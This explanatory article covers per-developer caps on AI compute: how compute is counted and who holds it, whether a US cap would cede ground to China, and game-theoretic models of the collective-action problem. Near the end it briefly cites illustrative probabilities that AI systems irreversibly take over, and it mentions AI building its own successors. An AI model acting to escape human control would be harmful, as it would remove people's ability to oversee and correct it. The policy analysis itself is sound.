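# Unilateral and reciprocal compute caps on AI developers

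## What a compute cap on each developer is, and who holds the compute

A compute cap is a limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. A per-entity cap limits how much computing power one organisation, whether a company or a state project, may own or use for AI, counted across all its sites and everything it trains or runs. Some supporters want to stop any single company from gathering too much power. Others want to slow the development of AI systems that nobody may be able to control. The usual objection is that a company that holds back may lose its place to a competitor, and a country that holds back its companies may lose its place to another country. At present, the rivalry between countries is mostly between the United States and China. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether a cap applies to one actor alone or to its rivals too, and on whether an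 actor can promise restraint that starts only when the others accept it.

### Compute, and why it is easier to count than software

"Compute" means computing power. Developers use it for training, which produces a model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and for inference, which is running the finished model when somebody uses it. They also use a lot of it for experiments. All of this work runs on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres.

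One can measure compute in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI compute exists and who has it, converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 chip, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and software, and it works better for training than for other uses.

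Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives the standard argument for regulating hardware even though the worry is about what the software can do. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change in an instant. Chips have none of these properties. They are scarce and expensive, and their supply chain is so narrow that checking a limit would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

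Compute is still hard to count, though. In July 2026, Epoch's register of the largest AI data centres listed more than 60 sites, running or under construction, but these represent only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). The rest is in smaller or less visible places. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

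### What a cap has to specify

Many proposals for compute limits apply to a single AI system. Keep the Future Human, for instance, proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total compute behind any model's output and another limit on the speed at which a model runs. A company could obey both and still build as many such systems as it could afford. A per-entity cap prevents this because it applies to all the compute an organisation holds.

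There is also a practical case for capping the developer rather than each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that safety rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models, with total spending on compute or on research as a possible trigger. They do not propose a cap, but their objections to per-model thresholds also apply to per-model caps. One objection is that a threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill of that year. Another is that "training compute" is hard to define. It is unclear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, a failed run that was restarted from an earlier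 checkpoint, or all later use of a model that keeps learning after release. A cap on all the compute a company holds avoids this problem of definition, because failed runs, synthetic data and inference all use the same chips.

A compute cap also has to specify whether it counts the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A cap on ownership would therefore barely affect these two leading developers directly, but it would heavily restrict Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company and rents much of it out. A cap on use would shift the burden to the developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to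 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those chips would count towards SpaceX's cap under an ownership rule and Anthropic's under a usage rule.

Other cases are less clear. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models on their own cloud services for their own customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding this capacity changes a developer's total by around 10–25%. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside a company that also uses AI chips to choose advertisements, and the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Some data centres belong to joint ventures. If the law treated every subsidiary as a separate entity, a company could multiply its allowance by splitting itself up. Similarly, a government that directs several laboratories could present them as independent,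 and a rival government would have good reason to count them as one.

A cap can be set as an absolute amount or as a share of the world total. The choice matters because the total is growing fast, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The latest figures show slightly slower growth. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's compute and an absolute cap holds its compute at the current amount. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the company's share falls to about 3% after one year and 1% after two.

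A share cap instead limits a company to a fraction of total compute. Let *s* be the permitted share, *C* the company's compute and *R* everybody else's. The rule *C* ≤ *s*(*C* + *R*) rearranges to *C* ≤ *R* × *s*/(1 − *s*), so with a permitted share of 10% the company may hold one-ninth of what everybody else holds. If the others triple their compute, the company's limit triples too. A share cap therefore adjusts automatically to rivals' compute, but it sets no absolute limit on how much anyone can hold.

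### Two reasons for a cap, and what they imply about acting alone

According to the argument from concentrated power, if AI comes to do much of a society's work, whoever controls it has power over everyone else, and a cap on each entity's compute spreads that control more widely. Americans who fear that one American company could dominate their markets or politics can address that fear with a cap that applies only in the United States. The cap need not reduce the country's total compute, because other American companies can buy the chips that the largest one is barred from buying. It may still put the country at a disadvantage against foreign rivals if no company is then large enough to do the biggest training runs. But someone who holds this view has a reason to support a unilateral cap, and needs rivals to join only to the extent that this disadvantage is serious.

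The argument from danger is that some AI systems would be unsafe no matter who built them, so development should slow down or stop before reaching them. (Deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve, by a compute cap or by other means, is now called "pacing".) Compute is used here as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. On this view, acting alone achieves much less. Keep the Future Human argues that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving, and that competition makes it very hard for any party to stop by itself. The essay therefore calls for governments to restrain companies and to make agreements with each other to restrain themselves. Someone who accepts the danger can still favour going first, but only if they also think that the leader's restraint slows the followers or makes an agreement more likely.

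A per-entity cap also suits the argument from danger less well than the argument from concentrated power, because it limits how much compute each developer can have but not how many developers there are. Twenty capped companies could together do a great deal of research, so the cap slows progress only to the extent that progress depends on one organisation having a very large stock of chips.

### Who holds the compute now

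Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the chips sold up to the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents. The five largest US data centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called "hyperscalers") owned 71% of this compute, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designs itself.

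Compute use is less lopsided than compute ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers use for research, training and inference. Frontier developers are companies that build models at or near the highest current capability.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
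| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an artefact of the estimates. The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Not every chip sold was already running. In Epoch's reference case, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and the five developers used about 38% of them. If installation was slower, the operating total drops to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest went to things like recommendation systems for social media and advertising, smaller developers, and models whose weights anyone can download.

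That share is probably rising. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold, because the chips also improved. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and around 80% in five. Epoch presents this as naive arithmetic rather than a forecast, and doubts that the industry could keep up that pace without an economic transformation. Still, the calculation gives some idea of how soon a cap on shares could start to bind.

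The gap between countries is larger still. Epoch's figures for the end of 2025 gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers. That count left out chips smuggled past US export controls and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of everything China had, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. That is about a tenth of the world's AI compute and not much more than OpenAI used by itself.

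National shares based on customs records, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, give a similar result. Customs records are useful here because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022. 何 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, since its chips are weaker. These shares are by country of import, so they do not exactly match the ownership figures.

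Individual sites differ in size by a similar margin. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch in November. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat those units could remove, and hence how much power the buildings could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

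A shortage of chips, not electricity, holds China back. Everlyn and colleagues give 56 gigawatts for data centres of every kind in the United States and over 24 for those in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

A cap written in megawatts would allow a developer with Huawei chips only about half the computing power it allowed a developer with Nvidia chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, based on the 170 megawatts given in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, while the mix of recent Nvidia chips in Epoch's model of OpenAI gets about 945. A cap written in operations would treat the two developers alike, but if it were set near the computing power of today's largest US developers, it would at first restrain American companies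 and hardly any Chinese ones.

### Unilateral, reciprocal and conditional adoption

A unilateral cap is one that an actor adopts whatever its rivals do. If Congress limited the compute of every American developer, and the law made no mention of China, that would be a unilateral cap for the United States. (For any one American company the same law would look quite different, since its domestic competitors would be under it too.)

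A reciprocal cap binds each actor only while specified others are also bound. For example, the United States and China might agree to hold every developer on their territory to the same limit, and either government could lift its limit if the other stopped enforcing its own.

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a limit if a stated condition is met, usually that named rivals accept it too. Until then, the actor that made the promise can carry on as before. For example, a developer might pledge to stop adding chips on the day its four largest competitors sign the same pledge. It could keep buying chips until that day.

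## Does a country that caps itself give ground to its rivals?

The usual argument against acting alone is that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called that argument "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, while discussing American legislation to measure, and perhaps one day restrict, the risks of AI systems. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for coordinated pacing that would not sacrifice the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, Amodei's position is that developers in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

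Neither the interview nor the essay was about a cap on each developer's compute. For such a cap, the argument needs five premises:

1. The cap binds, so that at least one leading developer has less compute than it would otherwise have.
2. Nobody else in the country uses the freed compute for the same purpose.
3. Rivals abroad can expand.
4. Rivals can keep advancing without the leader's progress to draw on.
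5. Losing the lead does lasting harm.

### What a cap takes away

A cap set above the compute any developer has doesn't restrict anyone until a developer reaches it. Even a lower cap may reduce research by less than it reduces total compute, because the developer can choose what to give up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which argues for limiting the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% for serving customers. Suppose that company has 20 units of compute and a cap cuts it to 8. It could put all 8 into research, where it had been using about 13. Its total compute would fall by 60%, but its research compute would fall by less than 40%. It would also lose its customers, so few companies could keep this up for long.

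Suppose country A has five developers with 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 units of compute, and the largest developer in its rival, country B, has 5. If A caps each developer at 8 units, its three largest have to give up 12, 2 and 2 units, which leaves a surplus of 16.

| | Before the cap | Cap of 8, surplus idle | Cap of 8, two new developers take the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's developers | 20, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 |
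| A's total | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| B's largest project, relative to A's largest | one quarter | five-eighths | five-eighths |

In both cases B's largest project gains on A's, even though B has bought no new chips. So A has lost ground if the race depends on the largest project. If it depends on total compute, A has lost ground only if the surplus goes unused.

Someone else would probably buy the surplus chips, since AI chips are scarce. Supporters of a cap who want to spread power more widely would welcome that. Those who want to slow dangerous research would rather the chips were switched off or used to serve customers, so they have to accept a greater loss to the country.

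In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published before 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American one. The argument has some merit. Two competing companies with 8 units of compute each achieve less than one company with 16, because they keep their results secret and repeat each other's experiments.

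Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a way to estimate the loss. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed follows the square root of compute, A's largest developer would start out twice as fast as B's, with 4 times the compute, and end up about 1.26 times as fast, with 1.6 times the compute. The cap would remove most of its advantage in speed, but not all of it.

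Total compute matters more for what a country can do with AI it already has. Parrack points out that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. Parrack concludes that the United States can pace its research without losing its main advantage, which is compute rather than a few months' research lead. But this kind of pacing limits the compute laboratories use for research while they keep deploying AI at full scale. A cap on all the compute a developer holds would reduce the country's advantage if the surplus lay idle. In the example, A's total falls by about a third.

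Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories, and sees the number of strong laboratories as China's advantage. Chinese developers have come close to the frontier without any project on the American scale. Unless they did so by copying, that is some evidence against Harithas's view that the biggest project is what counts.

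Defenders of regulation often reply that it would reduce a country's lead very little. Scott Alexander makes this case in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He discusses bills such as California's SB 53, which make the largest developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report accidents. After asking people at AI laboratories, Alexander estimates that complying costs about 1% of a training run, and he allows another 1% for the rules likely to come next. A country that could train a model ten times as large as its rival's could then train one about 9.8 times as large. He thinks export policy matters far more. He cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling went on at its usual rate, and about twice as much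 if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China.

This is a good argument for SB 53, but it does not apply to a compute cap, because the cap in the example takes 60% of the largest developer's compute, not 2%. Alexander concedes that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially could one day matter, especially if they come after China has solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

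Parrack gives another reason to think that pacing loses little ground. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a company that went more steadily might arrive no later. This is plausible for rules that make developers more careful, but a cap on chips does not do that by itself, and a company with fewer chips might take more risks with them.

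### Whether rivals can expand

After the cap, A's largest developer has 8 units and B's has 5, so B's must grow by 60% to catch up. That would take about five months if it tripled every year, roughly as the world's AI compute has been doing. Under a fixed cap, A's position relative to B therefore worsens every month for as long as B can get chips.

At present China cannot easily get advanced AI chips. Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and that fraction will halve in 2027, according to a forecast cited in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Chinese output can grow a good deal and still fall further behind if Nvidia's grows faster.

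Much of China's compute comes from abroad. In an August 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) estimates that the United States makes 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 10 times as much to use. It attributes the difference to four channels: US-approved sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200; smuggling; foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies; and cloud services that Chinese developers rent abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on some of Nvidia's best chips through cloud services in Thailand.

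The US government can influence all four channels, so whether China expands quickly is partly an American decision. A cap could make that decision harder, because if American developers are barred from buying more chips, Nvidia has chips left over and a stronger reason to lobby for selling them to China. In the example, B's largest project needs only 3 of A's 16 surplus units to reach the cap. Parrack lists a failure of export controls among the main objections to pacing, and that objection is at least as serious for a cap on chips.

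A rival can also enlarge its biggest project without new chips by pooling the ones it has. Suppose B has 10 units in all. Before the cap, merging all of B's developers would have produced a project half the size of A's largest. Under the cap, the merged project would be larger than any A allows. Harithas expected China to pool its chips to some extent. He thought it could already assemble 100,000 chips for one training run, as xAI had done in Memphis, and could perhaps follow American companies to 300,000 or 500,000, but would fail once a single model needed millions.

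By November 2026 China had reached roughly the 100,000 mark, judging by Huawei's campus at Horinger. China could still pool its compute, which limits how low an American cap could safely go. Since China's total stock is not much larger than what OpenAI uses, a cap well below OpenAI's level would leave every American developer smaller than a merged Chinese project. A merger would be slow and expensive, though, because the chips are of different makes, are spread across many sites and are already in use.

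### How far ahead the United States is

There is no agreed way to measure the lead. One measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from more than 50 tests. SCSP's October 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives approximate figures for the gap between the best American and Chinese models on this index. The gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had risen to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

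The apparent size of the American lead over China depends on the index used. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October 2026, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scores 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 considers the new version fairer because what matters now is whether a model can work on hard problems by itself for a long time. If so, the old version understated the American lead.

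Analysts who measure the gap in time mostly put it at four to nine months. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the American lead at about four to eight months in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

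| Source | Date | US lead | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | at least several months | 12–24 months if the US closes chip loopholes and stops distillation |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 4–8 months | about a year for China to catch up if the US halted |
| IFP | August 2026 | about 8 months | about 7 months more from countering distillation; over 2 years in the best case |
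| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 6–9 months | no estimate |

The AI Futures Project, writing about ways for the United States to pace its own developers, chiefly by limiting what they do with their compute, argues that they have room to slow down. Three months earlier, Anthropic used similar facts to argue for extending the American lead. Anthropic says in its paper that Chinese laboratories have talented staff but too few chips, and that they stay close by getting hold of American chips and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic sells such models and has a commercial interest in rules against copying them. But if its description is accurate, it also supports slowing down, because developers that rely this much on American chips and models would find it hard to overtake American developers that slowed down.

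### How much of China's progress comes from American models

The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Today's estimates of it come from a period in which the leader has been moving fast and supplying new models to copy, and a binding cap would change both conditions. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers.

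A simple model shows why the division matters. Let *G* be the lead in months, *h* the homegrown share of the follower's progress, and *v* the leader's speed as a fraction of its present speed. Suppose that both countries now advance at the same rate, and that the American-derived share of Chinese progress slows in step with American progress. The follower then moves at *h* + (1 − *h*)*v* and the leader at *v*. The gap closes at the difference between them, *h*(1 − *v*), so the follower catches up after *T* months, where

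*T* = *G* / (*h*(1 − *v*)).

If the leader halts, *v* is 0 and *T* is *G*/*h*. The AI Futures Project's figures, a lead of 4 to 8 months and a year to catch up, imply that *h* is between one third and two thirds. With a lead of 6 months and a homegrown share of one half, China would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted and 24 if it continued at half speed. If Chinese developers depended on nobody, they would need 6 and 12 months respectively.

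By this reckoning, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead is too strict, because the time available is longer than the lead, though still not very long. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make AI systems safer, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone.

The model is crude. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time after progress stopped, and they might become more self-reliant once there was less to copy. The homegrown share is also little more than a guess. *America First* (summer 2026), an essay that asks whether the United States could pace AI progress without a treaty, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models alone might slow everyone. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of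 each foreign model derives from American ones.

There is much better evidence that Chinese companies copy American models than there is of how much copying helps them. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP lists over 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. It cautions that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that distillation caused it, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (July 2026), calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, yet Anthropic attributes about eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot. These are minimum counts over different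 periods, but they support SCSP's caution, because they hardly suggest that the companies that copy most have the best models.

IFP reports an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, nearly doubling it. If the United States stopped Chinese developers from distilling its models, it could slow down for longer without losing its lead, but its slowdown would do less to slow China. Capping compute is also an indirect way to limit copying, because copiers can distil only the models that companies let people use. A company could keep its best model from them without giving up building it.

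### Stolen models

Rivals can also steal a model outright instead of copying its behaviour through distillation. Toner (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate in April that Chinese companies could obtain models, algorithmic secrets and training data through hacking and insiders. IFP says that a well-resourced, state-backed group can already steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and that AI companies cannot yet prevent it. Parrack calls a lead illusory if China could take it over in a night.

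The AI Futures Project sees the risk of theft as a reason to slow down. If American companies with poor security race to build AI systems that surpass people, China may have the same systems soon afterwards. If the companies slowed their research and hurried to improve security, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it matters most. Alexander argues similarly that SB 53, a milder rule, helps keep spies out by making large developers report how they protect unreleased weights.

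This works only if the companies use the time to improve security. A cap does not prevent theft by itself, and if security stays poor, it makes a theft more damaging. If B steals A's best model, A's lead in models is worth less and its lead in compute matters more, because A needs that compute to pull ahead again. A's largest developer has four times the compute of B's largest without the cap, but only 1.6 times as much with it.

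The AI Futures Project also counts on the United States being able to speed up again if China came close to dominance. That is easy if the limit applies only to how companies use the chips they already have. If it applies to how many chips they may own, they would first have to buy more chips and build the data centres, which is much harder.

The United States would also need to notice Chinese advances in time to respond. Harithas expected China to hide its breakthroughs and thought the United States might learn of major advances one to two years late. If catching up takes about a year, that would be too late. So far Chinese developers have been fairly open. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights less than two weeks later. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which would make it riskier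 for the United States to slow down and watch for Chinese advances.

### What a lost lead would cost

Anthropic argues in detail that losing the lead in AI does lasting harm. It says that the countries that build the most capable systems will set the rules for AI, and that an authoritarian government could use AI for surveillance and repression without depending on human enforcers. Armed forces could put a new capability to use within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model that capable, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had such a tool. Anthropic also expects leads to grow, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build models that help design their successors.

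Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks "Lead in what?", by how much and for how long. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, which moving up one place in a ranking of models would not do. A system that could attack American weapons in ways defenders could neither detect nor counter would be such a lead. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, also doubt how real the race is, and compare the alarm over DeepSeek in 2025 to that over Sputnik, a satellite the size of a beach ball, in 1957.

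Alexander thinks China's strategy is to accept models a year or two behind the best and put them to work faster in factories, robots and drones. If so, the harm from a cap might depend largely on whether it left American developers enough compute to serve their customers.

Some people who want the United States to race expect powerful AI to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz argues that their case depends on four assumptions: that such an AI is possible, that the United States could build it soon enough, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is still the best choice after China has reacted. Mateusz doubts the second assumption most. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan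 and Iraq, yet it could not impose its will on any of them. The same doubt should apply to China, which probably could not use a lead in AI to dominate the United States if the United States could not do the reverse. This doubt weakens Anthropic's argument less, since a government could use AI to repress its own citizens and break into foreign networks without dominating another country.

The answer depends largely on whether leads grow. Anthropic describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finishing line, and in such a contest a country that fell behind could presumably recover. Recovery becomes much harder if AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, because a head start of a few months could then turn into a large gap. Amodei believes this process began to speed up progress across the industry in the summer of 2026, and 祁 suspects this is why American models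 have widened their lead again.

But the same process is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. The faster AI improves itself, the more a country loses by giving up its lead, and the more dangerous it is to continue at full speed. The AI Futures Project illustrates this trade-off with numbers that are made up but not frivolous. It puts the chance that AI systems irreversibly take over at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at about 40% under strict American regulation that still keeps the country ahead of China. Someone who accepts figures like these would give up a good deal of the lead for safety, while someone who thinks the danger is small would give up very little.

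Keeping a very large lead also has dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI with human-level general abilities, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

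## The collective-action problem as a game

After a hockey stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969, *Newsweek* looked into why professional players still went without helmets. Some were vain, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish not to wear one, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. The economist Thomas Schelling used the story to introduce *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of either-or choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

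A country or developer that caps its compute alone gives rivals an advantage, while a cap on everyone need not change who is ahead. Arguments that appeal to rivalry usually treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, even though the rival is making the same calculation. Game theory is the study of choices that depend on each other in this way.

### Why each side races

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to cap their developers' compute or let them race, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are illustrative.

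| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B caps, A gets 3 by capping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by capping and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, which makes racing the dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both capped.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately and who each gain by betraying the other. Trust does not solve the problem, because even if A were certain that B would cap, A would still race and get 4 instead of 1. For both sides to cap, either the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing, or each side's choice has to depend on the other's.

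*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a game of this kind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) It assumes that governments care more about relative capability than about absolute safety, because a rival could dominate them now, while losing control of an AI system is a later danger. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone to make its systems safer loses security, and competition pushes every country to do as little safety work as it can get away with.

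### A disaster that hits both sides

The first table leaves out the danger that makes many people want a cap. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability *r* of a disaster that costs each side *L*, including a side that capped. The expected loss is then *rL*, and it comes off every payoff except the one for mutual capping. With *rL* = 2, which could be a 10% chance of losing 20, the table becomes:

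| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Racing is no longer dominant. If B caps, A now prefers to cap too, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because −1 is more than −2. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cap if the other caps and to race if the other races. It has two equilibria, one where both cap and one where both race, because in either case neither side would want to change its choice alone.

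What A should do depends on how likely it thinks B is to cap. Call that probability *p*. A's expected payoffs are

- from capping: 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*rL*
- from racing: 4*p* + (1 − *p*) − *rL*, which is 1 + 3*p* − *rL*

Capping is at least as good when 3*p* − *rL* + *p* × *rL* ≥ 1 + 3*p* − *rL*, which simplifies to

*p* ≥ 1/(*rL*).

Capping lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does (from 4 to 3 if B caps, from 1 to 0 if B doesn't), and it prevents the disaster only if B caps too. A therefore gives up 1 for a probability *p* of avoiding a loss of *rL*, and should cap if *p* × *rL* is at least 1. With *rL* = 2, A should cap if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. With *rL* = 10, a 10% chance is enough. If *rL* is below 1, A does better by not capping even if B is certain to cap, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

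Verification can help only if *rL* is above 1. Inspectors who could show each government that the other was keeping its cap would raise *p*, which might be all an agreement needed. If *rL* is below 1, the same evidence would show each government that it could safely cheat. Schelling similarly distinguishes better outcomes that sustain themselves once everyone expects them from those that need coercion or an enforceable contract.

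Trust is needed because both sides share the disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the AI race, developers who skip safety work move faster but risk a setback that falls on them alone. If the risk in the table were private in this way, A would cap whenever *rL* was above 1, whatever it expected B to do. When the risk is shared, a country that expects its rival to race can't change whether it suffers the disaster. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is based on this point. The catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options, so making it larger need not deter anyone. In the table, it cancels out only in the column where B races, so the size of the disaster still matters a great deal if B might cap.

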